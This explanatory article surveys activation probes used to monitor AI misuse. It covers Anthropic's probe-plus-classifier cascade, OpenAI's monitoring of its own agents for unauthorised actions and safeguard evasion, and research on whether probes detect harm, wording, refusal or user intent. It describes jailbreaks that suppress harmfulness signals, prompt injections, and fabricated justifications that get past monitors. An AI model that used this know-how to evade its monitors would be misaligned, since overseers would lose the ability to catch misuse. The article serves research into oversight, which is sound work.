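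For one of those probes, the researchers appended a question to each prompt, asking the model whether the text contained harmful biological information, and read the activation at the end of the question. They intended this to make the model gather the relevant information in one place. The probe did no better than an ordinary probe with a moving average, and the added text required more computation.

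In the 2026 tests, the probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier combined outperformed either one alone and a pair of text classifiers. The researchers chose the best mix for each pair on the same data they used for the final comparison, which makes all the combinations look somewhat better than they are. For the probe and Haiku 4.5, though, a simple average did almost as well. The text classifiers' rankings of the attacks were more similar to each other than to the probe's.

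Anthropic suggests that a probe helps because, when Claude processes a dubious request, its activations contain patterns that amount to "this seems harmful" before it has formed a response. The company compares these patterns to gut intuitions. The experiments did not test this idea. They show that a probe can predict the labels from activations and that it makes different mistakes from a text classifier, but a probe that responded mainly to chemical vocabulary might do both.

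Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had raised the possibility that probes hold up worse under direct attack, because they are part of the model being attacked. They had tested the probes only against people who were attacking other classifiers and did not know about the probes.

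### Results on live traffic

Anthropic built the production version of the system for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a probe on that model's own activations. The probe scores every exchange while the model writes. When its score crosses a threshold, a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × text classifier

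If the probe outputs +2 and the text classifier outputs −3, the combined score is −0.25, or 0.44 after the sigmoid, so a threshold of 0.5 would let the exchange through. The text classifier can outweigh the probe, but the probe still affects the combined score.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues evaluated the system in a shadow deployment from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, scoring production traffic without acting on the results. The escalation and refusal rates given earlier, 5.5% and 0.05%, mean that more than 99% of the probe's alarms would not have led to a refusal. A first-stage alarm is weak evidence of harm by design, since a false alarm only uses some extra computing.

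The paper does not report how many of the queries marked for refusal were harmful. It defines 0.05% as the share of all queries refused, whereas Anthropic calls it the refusal rate on harmless queries. Under the paper's definition, the false positive rate could be well below 0.05%.

Both publications compare the 0.05% with 0.38% for the first Constitutional Classifiers, a drop of 87%. It would be natural to credit the probe with this improvement, but the production figures for all four designs in the paper suggest otherwise:

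| Design | Compute, relative to the older design | Share of production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate text classifiers for input and output (the older design) | 100% | 0.073% |
| One text classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Anthropic's later version of the older design refused 0.073% of queries, so most of the drop from 0.38% came before Anthropic added the probe. The two newer designs without a probe refused slightly fewer queries than the one with a probe. These rates come from separate deployments, so small differences between them may reflect changes in traffic or thresholds.

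The probe's clearest benefit is that it reduces compute. Anthropic reports a fortyfold reduction relative to the single exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four designs. Switching to two text classifiers, along with newer models and more efficient software, accounts for a factor of 5.4, and the probe accounts for roughly another 8. The first of the two text classifiers used about 77% of their combined compute, so replacing it with a probe that uses almost none would cut relative compute from 27.8% to about 6.4%. The probe also escalates only 5.5% of traffic, compared with about 10% for the classifier it replaces, which brings the figure down to the reported 3.5%. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic puts the overhead at roughly 1% of the compute used to run the model.

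Human testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the production system. They found one serious weakness but no single method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. These results are for the whole cascade, and the probe might do better or worse without the text classifier behind it.

### OpenAI's public models

OpenAI introduced probes of this kind, which it calls activation classifiers, with Sol and Terra, the two larger GPT-5.6 models. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the classifiers as "focused on sensitive domains" and able to stop unsafe answers during generation. NeuralTrust, an AI security company, explains in its account of the card that an alarm pauses the reply while a separate check decides whether to block it or let it continue. In Anthropic's system, too, the probe's alarm alone does not decide whether a reply is blocked.

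The description could mean a classifier for a sensitive domain, which would flag any detailed discussion of, say, computer viruses, or a classifier for unsafe answers, which should pass a virus researcher's harmless question. Either could make sense as a first stage. For GPT-5, OpenAI already used a text classifier that only decided whether content was related to biology, and left the judgement about danger to a check that used more compute. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues contrast this approach with Anthropic's, whose first stage is supposed to detect attempts to get round the safeguards. An alarm on an innocent biology question is therefore correct for a first stage that targets subject matter, but an error for Anthropic's probe.

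OpenAI reports that Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. The figure covers all the safeguards combined, and the increase can come from better detection, lower thresholds or both. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards can hinder benign users, and it lets people using ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex retry a prompt on a less capable model.

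### OpenAI's own agents

OpenAI expanded its internal monitoring in the summer of 2026, after a security incident involving the company Hugging Face and early signs that its upcoming model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. These monitors watch AI agents that run code and use other tools during training, testing and research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes activation classifiers that run at every token the model produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators. The investigators check the agent's actions, any available written reasoning and the full sequence of events for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

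OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity appears. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI requires this monitoring during reinforcement learning and evaluations whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. In August it extended the monitoring to all use of Astra with tools.

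OpenAI evaluates the layered system it described in October 2026 by using recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the monitors.

An agent's action is hard to label from its text alone. The same command to delete a folder may be routine in one task and destructive in another, depending on what the agent had permission to do. A probe can tell the two apart only if the activations at that point reflect the earlier instructions in a form it can use. OpenAI's August description lists what the investigators look for but not the examples used to train the activation classifiers, so it is unclear whether the probes were meant to detect unauthorised actions or just sensitive ones.

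OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute of the work it covers, though this varies widely between tasks. Since a probe uses very little compute, most of the increase presumably comes from the models that investigate its alarms. A company running investigations on this scale has a practical reason to care whether its probes respond to misbehaviour or only to work where misbehaviour is possible.

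### What the companies have not published

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published an analysis of which features affect its probes' scores. Anthropic's ablations show which training choices reduce missed attacks, but not how the score would change if only the subject, wording or apparent purpose of a request changed. Klein's edits to restaurant reviews show how this could be tested. A similar test of a production probe would need pairs of exchanges that differ in a single respect, such as a question about a dangerous pathogen and the same question about a harmless one.

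The companies also haven't published error rates by topic or by group of users, and an average over all traffic can hide large differences. Anthropic's system marked 0.05% of queries for refusal. If all of those queries were harmless and came from people working in biology and chemistry, and those people sent 1% of all queries, the system would refuse 5% of their queries and none of anyone else's. The same published average could also result from refusals spread evenly over all users, or from refusals that were all correct.

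## Harmful content, subject matter and wording

For a misuse monitor, a text has harmful content if it gives or asks for real help in causing serious harm. These texts are usually about sensitive subjects such as weapons or hacking. Many are worded as requests for instructions, and chat models with safety training tend to refuse them. Each of these properties is therefore a possible proxy for harm.

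Minimal pairs, which are pairs of texts that differ in only one respect, help to tell the properties apart:

| What changes | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Explain how thieves broke into the retailer's customer database. | Explain how to break into the retailer's customer database. |
| Subject | Explain how thieves broke into the retailer's customer database. | Explain how engineers backed up the retailer's customer database. |
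| Wording | Explain how to break into the retailer's customer database. | What are the steps for breaking into the retailer's customer database? |

A monitor for harmful content should react strongly only to the change in the first row. Google's developers use harmless questions like the one in that row as hard negatives. The exact point at which content becomes harmful is a matter of policy, since a detailed enough history of one breach would help someone carry out the next. Refusal is a property of the model's response, so researchers study it by comparing harmful requests that a model refuses with those it answers.

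### Probes that reacted to phrasing

Probes often do very well on standard tests. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three benchmarks (F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful cases caught). It concludes that simple classifiers can read safety information already present in the activations of the Llama model it studied. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) asked whether probes with such scores detect harm at all.

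The harmful prompts came from seven public collections and the harmless ones from four others, two of ordinary instructions and two of factual questions. The language models came from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families and had between 4 and 72 billion parameters. Each probe read the last layer's activation at the end of the prompt and learned to separate one harmful collection from a harmless one. On new prompts from the same two collections, accuracy was consistently above 98%.

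The researchers then tested some of the probes on other collections. These probes had learned from Alpaca, a collection of harmless instructions, and one harmful collection. The ranges below cover seven language models:

| Harmful collection in training | Accuracy on familiar collections | Harmless prompts passed (Dolly) | Harmful prompts flagged (HarmBench) | Harmful prompts flagged (AdvBench) |
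|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 79.2–87.6% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 89.0–95.2% | 0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

Random guessing would have flagged about half of the harmful prompts. The probes in the second row flagged far fewer, so the new harmful prompts must have shared some feature that the probes had learned to associate with harmless text. Sentence form is a plausible candidate. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist mostly of commands, so a probe that treated commands as harmless would miss most of the new harmful prompts. Sentence form can't be the whole explanation, because Dolly contains many questions and the probes classified most of its prompts as harmless too.

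For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers, which use only counts of words and short word sequences. On familiar collections, the classifiers' accuracy was between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%. Wording alone is therefore enough to do well on the standard test. The probes may still have relied on something other than wording, since two classifiers can reach the same answers from different evidence.

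A more direct test removed the harm and kept the phrasing. GPT-4o rewrote harmful prompts with the same grammar and length but harmless content, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these prompts. GPT-4o then reworded the harmless versions of two collections without changing their meaning, and the probes correctly passed 83% to 100% of them. The results for Llama 3.1 8B on AdvBench can be arranged as a crossed set:

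| | Original phrasing | New phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Nearly all flagged | Not tested |
| Harmless | 79.4% flagged | 4.0% flagged |

The bottom row is good evidence that phrasing can push harmless text over the threshold, but much weaker evidence that harmful content had no effect. The study reports only whether a prompt crossed the threshold, so the bomb prompt may have scored well above the bread prompt even if the probe flagged both. Filling the empty cell would show whether rewording also hides harmful requests. Some of the rewritten prompts were also odd. GPT-4o was told to use similar-sounding replacements, with "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example. The probes may have flagged some prompts for their strangeness, which rewording would probably have reduced.

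The probes also responded to individual words. They flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which use alarming words in harmless contexts, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a computer process.

Wang and colleagues saw similar failures with activations from early, middle and late layers, with three kinds of classifier, and with models before and after chat training. They conclude that the problem is inherent to probing. But all the probes learned from the same kind of data, so the data could equally be the cause.

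The researchers also asked three of the language models directly whether each prompt was harmful, and the models answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that the models understand harm and that the probes fail to use that understanding. That may be true, but word counts could sort prompts from the same collections almost as well.

### Probes for high-stakes conversations

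McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, judged probes with a different target much more favourably. They define an interaction as high-stakes if the context indicates that the model's output or actions could have substantial real-world consequences. High-stakes interactions overlap with harmful ones but are not the same, so an alarm from a stakes probe does not by itself indicate misuse. A nurse who asks about the maximum dose of a drug is in a high-stakes conversation with no harmful content, while a request for a cruel joke about a colleague might break a company's rules even though the stakes are low.

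The training data was about 8,000 short texts written by GPT-4o. When the researchers just asked for high-stakes and low-stakes examples, the two groups differed too obviously in vocabulary. So they had GPT-4o first invent pairs of situations with the same subject area and type of person. In one pair, a teacher discovers that a chemical plant is illegally dumping waste into the sea, and another teacher finds that students are losing interest in a composting project. GPT-4o then wrote a message for each situation, keeping the two as similar as possible in tone, length, language and style.

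GPT-4o also graded each message for stakes from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded those with grades from 4 to 7 or with low confidence. They used a word-count classifier to find and remove messages dominated by telltale words such as "minor" or "trivial". Vocabulary was still a strong predictor of stakes. The word-count classifier's reported accuracy on the training data was 88.9%, and "crisis" and "emergency" were among the best predictors of high stakes.

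The main probes read a middle layer of Llama 3.3 70B and combined the tokens with attention weighting. The researchers tested them on six outside datasets, including medical reports, social media posts about mental health, attempts to elicit harmful answers and conversations with AI agents. Five of the six came from real people. The mean AUROC was 0.916, compared with more than 0.99 on new examples of the synthetic data. A probe on the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.887.

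McKenzie and colleagues found that the probes ranked conversations about as well as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters that read the text. Llama 3.3 70B itself, when asked to judge the stakes, reached 0.929. A classifier based on word statistics did far worse than the probe on the outside datasets, so the probe must have learned something that transferred better than the training vocabulary.

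Subject matter alone can't explain the average AUROC either. The researchers calculated AUROC within each dataset before averaging, so a probe that only recognised medical text would have gained little on a dataset made up entirely of medical reports. A probe could still have detected serious illnesses by name, however.

The AUROC overstates how well the probe would work as an alarm. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language model caught 55%. The researchers also removed ambiguous cases from the test data, which makes any classifier look better than it would on ordinary traffic. GPT-4o labeled both the training and test data, so the probe may have learned to detect what GPT-4o labels as high-stakes. In a check of 20 examples per dataset, human annotators agreed with GPT-4o's labels 87% of the time and with each other 78% of the time.

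Single words also caused the probe to make mistakes. It classified a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after the researchers deleted "emergency". Ethical language pushed the probe towards a low-stakes classification in some prompts, including one that advocated "responsible money laundering".

### Why the two studies disagree

The language model's size does not explain the difference. Wang and colleagues' probe on Llama 3.1 70B, trained with ForbiddenQuestions, flagged 0.5% of HarmBench, while McKenzie and colleagues got their good results with a model of the same size. The studies differ in what the probes could learn from their training data, what the labels meant and how the researchers measured success.

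Wang and colleagues trained each probe on harmful prompts from one source and harmless prompts from another, so the probe could have used any difference between the sources as a proxy for harmfulness. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) shows that such sources are easy to tell apart. A simple classifier using features extracted from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B identified which of 18 datasets a prompt came from with 95.4% accuracy on new prompts, compared with 5.6% for guessing. McKenzie and colleagues had the same model write both halves of each pair, which removed most such differences.

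The measures differ just as much. Suppose every harmful prompt in a new dataset scores 0.4 and every harmless one scores 0.1. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 flags none of them, but its AUROC is 1.0. Wang and colleagues reported decisions at a fixed threshold on collections that were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a general drop in scores would look like a complete failure to recognise harm. McKenzie and colleagues mainly reported AUROC, which such a drop would not affect. Their calibration results suggest that this matters, because the probes mostly underestimated the stakes on the outside datasets.

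Wang and colleagues' probes read only the last token, which may also have contributed. McKenzie and colleagues found that such probes performed consistently poorly.

Since the targets differ as well, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training data. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) isolates that effect for probes that detect prompt injections. A prompt injection is text that an attacker plants in material an AI agent reads, such as an email, to make the agent do something its user didn't ask for. These probes are usually trained to distinguish moments when an agent has just read an injection from other moments in the same attacked conversations. Using only seven numbers that describe the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts, a classifier with no access to the model reached an AUROC of 0.91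 to 0.98 on the standard test.

Kale and Vishwanath then gave the probes harder negatives. A "clean twin" is the same moment of the same task without the injection, and a "look-alike" contains a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. They also tested harmless instructions to human readers, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. The table gives medians over six open models, in applications that the probes had seen in training:

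| Probe | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions flagged | AUROC, attacks against clean twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 80% | 98% | 90% | 0.87 |
| Different linear classifier, same data | 59% | 95% | 81% | 0.92 |
| That classifier, with twins and look-alikes added to training | 17% | 11% | 33% | 0.98 |

The standard probe flagged most of the clean twins but still ranked the attacks above them fairly well, so it was detecting both the injections and the proxies. Wang and colleagues' probes may likewise have detected both harm and its proxies. Most of the improvement in the last row comes from the training data, and it extended to harmless instructions, which no probe had trained on. But in unfamiliar applications, the improved probe flagged 58% of attacks written as plain text, compared with 95% for the standard probe. An injection is defined by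 who is giving the instruction, so these results apply to harmful content only by analogy, but they count against the view that probes can learn only surface patterns.

Training on more sources may also help. *Prompted to Discriminate* used 13 benchmarks and always tested on one left out of training. On HarmBench, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B reached an AUROC of 0.81, which rose to 0.91 when the researchers appended a short instruction asking the model to classify the message. Wang and colleagues' two probes on the chat version of that model had flagged only 7.5% and 29% of HarmBench. AUROCs and detection rates aren't directly comparable, but an AUROC of 0.81 means that the probe still usually scored harmful messages above harmless ones.

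The appended instruction worked about as well when it asked the model to sort messages into "A" and "B" without mentioning malice, so *Prompted to Discriminate* does not claim that its probes detect harmfulness itself. The paper also compared the harmful prompts from each benchmark with a shared pool of harmless ones, so differences between sources could still have helped the probes tell them apart.

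Surface patterns are a problem for other safeguards too. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that models fine-tuned to resist prompt injection often react to text that looks like an attack, whatever its purpose.

### Harmfulness and refusal

A developer who needs labels quickly could run many prompts through a chat model and label as harmful the prompts it refuses. A probe trained on those labels would learn to predict refusals. This matters only if the model represents harmfulness and refusal differently, and Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found evidence that it does in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*.

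Chat software adds a few marker tokens after the user's message, and models refuse harmful requests much less often without those markers. This suggested that the refusal forms at the markers, after the model has processed the request. The researchers therefore compared activations at the last token of the request with activations at the last marker. They used requests from four groups: harmful and refused, harmless and answered, harmful but answered, and harmless but refused.

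The last two groups, harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused, separate harm from refusal. At the end of the request, both groups lay closer to requests that matched them in harmfulness. At the last marker, they lay closer to requests that got the same response. Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the average difference between harmful and harmless requests at the end of the request, and a refusal direction at the last marker. In Llama 2, the two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

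Adding either direction to the activations for a harmless request made the model refuse it, so this test did not distinguish the two directions. The researchers then described a user's request to the model and asked, "Could this user prompt cause harm?", with "Certainly" meaning yes. For a request to make a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is evidence that the model uses the harmfulness direction when it judges harm.

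The experiment doesn't separate harm from subject matter. The harmful and harmless requests presumably also differed in subject and vocabulary, so the harmfulness direction may partly represent dangerous topics. Adding a representation of explosives to a request about cake might also lead the model to answer "Certainly". Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varied more between categories of risk than the refusal direction did, so a harmfulness probe trained on one category may work less well on another.

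Suppose a probe is trained on refused and answered prompts, using refusals as the label for harmful content. The model receives 100 harmful requests and answers 20 of them, and receives 900 harmless requests and refuses 45. The labels then mark 125 requests as harmful, including the 45 harmless ones, and mark the 20 answered harmful requests as harmless. A probe that reproduces these labels perfectly detects 80% of harmful requests with a false positive rate of 5%, but it misses all 20 harmful requests that the model answered, the only ones for which the monitor could have prevented harm.

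Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, suppress the refusal signal but leave much of the harmfulness signal in place. They built a detector from the harmfulness signal and tested it on Qwen2 with harmful requests that used persuasion to get past the model. It classified 75% of them correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated text classifier. *HARC* (2026) found that harmfulness and refusal directions carried over to five model families without special tuning, but also that some jailbreaks suppress the harmfulness direction. A probe that relied on that direction would be vulnerable to those attacks.

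Labels based on written rules, like Anthropic's, avoid the direct problem, but refusal can still be a proxy for harmfulness if the monitored model refuses nearly all of the harmful training examples.

### Evidence for more than words

If a probe does better than a text-only classifier on prompts whose words don't reveal the label, its score must reflect something beyond the words. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* made this comparison in October 2026 on XSTest, which pairs safe and unsafe prompts that share an alarming word, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". The study trained on some groups of prompts and tested on groups with different alarming words. The best text-only classifier had an AUROC of 0.73, and the probes beat it by 0.15 to 0.20. Earlier probes by Wang and colleagues did badly on the safe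 half of XSTest, but those probes had not been trained on pairs like these.

On OR-Bench, the text-only classifier scored 0.64, and the probes' advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. Some of what the probes had learned was evidently specific to XSTest.

McKenzie and colleagues trained stakes probes on subsets of their synthetic data, such as the text in a single language, and tested them on the other subsets. The language, tone, length and style of the text had no significant effect on accuracy. A list of English keywords would not work in Hindi, so these probes must have used something closer to meaning, although the word for "emergency" could affect the activations similarly in both languages. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports that when models were fine-tuned to use ciphers that replace individual characters, probes trained on the original models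 still reached AUROCs of up to 0.9885.

The same study found that probes can react too strongly to sensitive biological terms in harmless prompts. So a probe can be insensitive to spelling and still respond to subject matter. As a remedy, the study proposes requiring evidence from several parts of a text before raising an alarm, so that one technical term is not enough to trigger it.

*The Illusion of Intent* reports what looks like the strongest evidence that probes depend on keywords. Removing the most predictive words lowered AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. A probe with no information would score about 0.5. A score below 0.10 means that the probe ranked harmless prompts above malicious ones more than 90% of the time, so the edited prompts must still have contained a strong cue that pointed the wrong way. The result shows that the probes depended heavily on the removed words, but it doesn't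 cleanly measure how well they can detect malicious prompts without those words.

In the OR-Bench study, probes flagged 59% to 81% of toxic prompts, 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and 0% to 3% of ordinary instructions. Flags were at least about 20 times as common among toxic prompts as among ordinary instructions, but only 1.4 to 2.8 times as common as among harmless prompts that sound dangerous. An alarm from one of these probes is strong evidence that a prompt at least sounds harmful, but much weaker evidence that it is harmful.

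## The user's intent

A user's intent is what the user means to do with the answer. It can differ from the intent the text expresses and from the intent the model attributes to the user. Suppose a burglar writes, "I'm a novelist. How would my character get past a burglar alarm?" The burglar's actual intent is to rob a house, while the expressed intent is to write a scene. The attributed intent is whatever purpose the model infers, which could be either.

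Descriptions of monitors often blur these distinctions. For example, United Nations University's explainer on Anthropic's newer classifiers, *From ‘Catching Bad Words’ to ‘Understanding Bad Intent’*, says the classifiers understand bad intent, but it also describes their probes as predicting whether content is harmful.

### Why identical texts get identical scores

No probe can reliably detect actual intent, for the following reasons:

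1. A model's activations depend only on its weights and the text it takes in, including earlier messages and any hidden instructions.
2. A probe's score depends only on those activations and the probe's own fixed weights.
3. A security tester and a criminal can send the same text to the same model.

Therefore, both get the same score, and no threshold flags one without the other. A larger probe or better training data would not help. The model may word its two replies differently by chance, but the differences carry no information about who asked.

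The best possible score for a text is the probability that its sender has ill intent, given everything in the text. This follows from the penalty used in training. If a share p of the people who send a text are malicious and the probe gives the text a score of s, the average penalty is

−p log(s) − (1 − p) log(1 − s)

which is lowest when s = p. If 1 in 1,000 senders is malicious, the ideal score is 0.001 for all of them, the criminals included. Among 100,000 senders, the monitor can either flag everyone, including 99,900 innocent people, or flag nobody and miss all 100 malicious ones.

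A probe that only distinguishes between requests can still have a high AUROC for users' actual intent, because some requests are more likely to come from malicious users. Suppose 9,000 users ask for help with a spreadsheet, none of them malicious, and 1,000 ask for code that exploits a known software flaw, of whom 10 are malicious. A probe that only distinguishes the two requests has an AUROC of 0.95. But if the monitor flags every exploit request, 990 of its 1,000 alarms are about innocent users.

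A probe can therefore learn only a limited amount about a user's intent, but it may still learn something. People who plan a crime may word their questions differently from people who investigate one. To measure how much the wording reveals, researchers would need to know what the users went on to do, and the usual datasets don't record this.

### What "intent" probes are trained on

In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) trained linear probes on 12 small models with 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca. The probes averaged an AUROC of 0.982 on a test set that also included prompts from three other collections. At a false positive rate of 1%, they caught 79.7% of harmful prompts. They worked almost equally well on models that other developers had altered to prevent refusals, so the scores did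 not depend on the model's ability to refuse.

The labels record which collection a prompt came from. Researchers write benchmark prompts to test models, so the actual intent behind even the "harmful" ones was presumably harmless. At best, the probes detect expressed intent, and they could easily have detected only punctuation, because every AdvBench prompt ended in a full stop and almost no Alpaca prompt did. Final punctuation alone separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99, but Llorente-Saguer removed it before training.

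*Latent Undertow* (2026) similarly describes its task as classifying user intent, but its malicious class consists of jailbreaks, prompt injections, unsafe requests and scam messages from public datasets.

There may also be no single "intent" direction. Llorente-Saguer obtained one direction from the last token's activation and another from the highest value of each activation component across the prompt. Both separated harmful from harmless prompts well, yet they were about 73 degrees apart, where 90 would mean unrelated. *NeuroFilter* (2026), which trained probes to detect attempts to extract private information, found that the relevant direction depended on the privacy context. A probe that detects attempts to extract medical records might therefore miss attempts to extract other private information.

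### The model's picture of its user

A probe could instead target the intent that the model attributes to the user. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the term "user model" for the inferences that a language model makes about its user during a conversation. In 2024, researchers used linear probes to find approximate representations of a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in a Llama 2 chat model. They built a dashboard that showed users what the model had inferred about them and let them change it.

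Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to intent in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*. They asked three open models multiple-choice questions about the user in each of about 58,000 texts, roughly half of them real conversations and half adversarial prompts. One question was whether the user's intent was more likely "good-faith" or "abusive". The models' answers served as the labels, so a "belief" in this study is an answer the model tends to give when asked.

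The researchers then compressed each activation to 128 numbers. They trained the compression so that a second copy of the model, which had not received the conversation, would give the same answers as the first when the result was added to it. On Llama 3.1 8B, probes predicted the model's answers about 13 user attributes, including gender, income and intent, with an average accuracy of 80% from the full activations, 77% from the compressed ones and 41% from random numbers. These accuracies measure agreement with the model's answers, which may be wrong about the user.

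Llama's representation of the user's intent appears to affect its behaviour. On 390 forbidden questions, the activation's position along the intent direction predicted with 88% accuracy whether Llama would refuse. Steering the model toward "benign" while it processed a set of harmful requests lowered its refusal rate from 98% to 62%. Steering along a gender direction or random directions lowered it only to 87%, so most of the drop was specific to the intent direction.

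Holmov and colleagues conclude that the model refuses partly because of whom it believes it is talking to. But most of the texts with apparent ill intent probably came from the adversarial prompts, so the direction may partly represent how harmful the request is. The gender control does not rule this out. Steering along a direction for harmful content, such as the one Zhao and colleagues found, would be a more informative comparison.

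The intent direction also nearly coincided with directions for hostility, distrust of AI and low tolerance for its errors, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91. A monitor that used the intent direction might therefore give higher scores to users who are merely rude or sceptical.

A model can also represent its user incorrectly in ways that affect its replies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. They used a method that translates activations into written descriptions, which suggested that the model persistently represented the user's first language as Russian. The researchers traced the behaviour to faulty training data. The method sometimes produces false details, but other tests supported its descriptions in this case. A probe that reads the intent a model attributes to its user would reproduce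 errors of this kind.

### Purposes that emerge over a conversation

A user's purpose may become clear only after several messages. Suppose 1 in 1,000 users is a burglar. A user asks how a common door lock works, then how to tell whether a house's owners are away, then how to silence its alarm. If a burglar is ten times as likely as any other user to send each message, given the messages before it, the ideal score rises from 0.001 to 0.01, then to 0.09, and then to 0.50, which none of the three questions would justify by itself.

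Because later activations draw on earlier tokens, a probe can reflect this accumulation if its training data include such conversations. Llorente-Saguer tested only single messages. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) trained linear probes on complete records of AI agents' work and found that they detected risk more reliably than dedicated safety models did from their outputs. But its labels mark whole records as safe or unsafe, and an agent can do something unsafe for a user who meant no harm.

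Users can also hide their purpose by splitting a request into separate questions. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of someone who wants to modify a virus so that it escapes the immune system. Instead of asking for this directly, the person can ask a series of ordinary biology questions, such as which parts of a virus's surface proteins antibodies recognise. If the person asks each question in a new conversation, no activation depends on more than one question.

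### Stated justifications

A user can also state a purpose, for example by claiming to have written permission to test a company's network. Such a claim is evidence only if honest and dishonest users make it at different rates. If 20% of both groups claim permission, the ideal score stays at 0.001. If dishonest users learn that the claim works and 80% of them make it, while the rate among honest users stays at 20%, the claim should raise the ideal score to about 0.004. A probe trained on older data could still give a lower score when a user makes the claim.

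KIberblick's German article *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026) was prompted by a developer whom Claude's safeguards stopped while he was checking his own project. It advises users to explain that the code is theirs and the work is defensive. A criminal can follow the same advice, and Wybitul notes that attackers can easily fabricate any context that a system infers from the conversation.

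Stated purposes can also make poor training data. Holmov and colleagues trained probes on prompts that began with a statement about the user, such as "I don't have much money." On new prompts of this kind, the probes for Llama had an average F1 score of 0.99. When the probes predicted what the model inferred from natural conversations, the score fell to 0.43, not far above the chance level of 0.34. A monitor trained on invented users who announce their plans might similarly fail to recognise unstated intent.

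### Signals from outside the conversation

A company often knows things about a user that the conversation doesn't contain, such as the account's history or a verified identity. The company can add this information to the model's input, where it can affect the activations, or use it separately when deciding how to treat the monitor's score.

Some software already adds a user's identity to the input. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues note in *User awareness in frontier models* that the coding tool Claude Code gives the model the e-mail address of the user's account. They sent 100 borderline requests to Claude Sonnet 5 under each of 280 identities. Compared with ordinary users, the model questioned the user's motives or demanded a justification 7.3 percentage points less often for Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training, and 14 points more often for the linguist Emily Bender. The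 study measured replies, so it doesn't show whether a misuse probe's score would also change. The researchers supplied all the identities, so the model was reacting to names it could not verify.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) keeps the evidence about users outside the conversation. Security professionals apply for access, and Anthropic adjusts its safeguards according to the tier it approves:

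| Tier | Work covered | Who can apply | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | Verified identity or business, description of the work |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, exploit development | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Proof of security work, such as accreditations or test reports |
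| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure to test it | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authority to test such systems, with a review involving the US government |

In-house teams that apply for Red Team Access must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This helps establish whether an attack is authorised, which no probe can determine because an authorised attack and a crime may involve identical prompts.

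Knowing whether a user is verified changes the probability that a given text was sent with ill intent. Suppose 100,000 people send the same prompt, 100 of them maliciously. If 40,000 of the senders are verified, including only 4 of the malicious ones, the ideal score is 0.0001 for verified users and 0.0016 for everyone else. The probe still gives everyone the same score, but the company can set a higher threshold for verified users.

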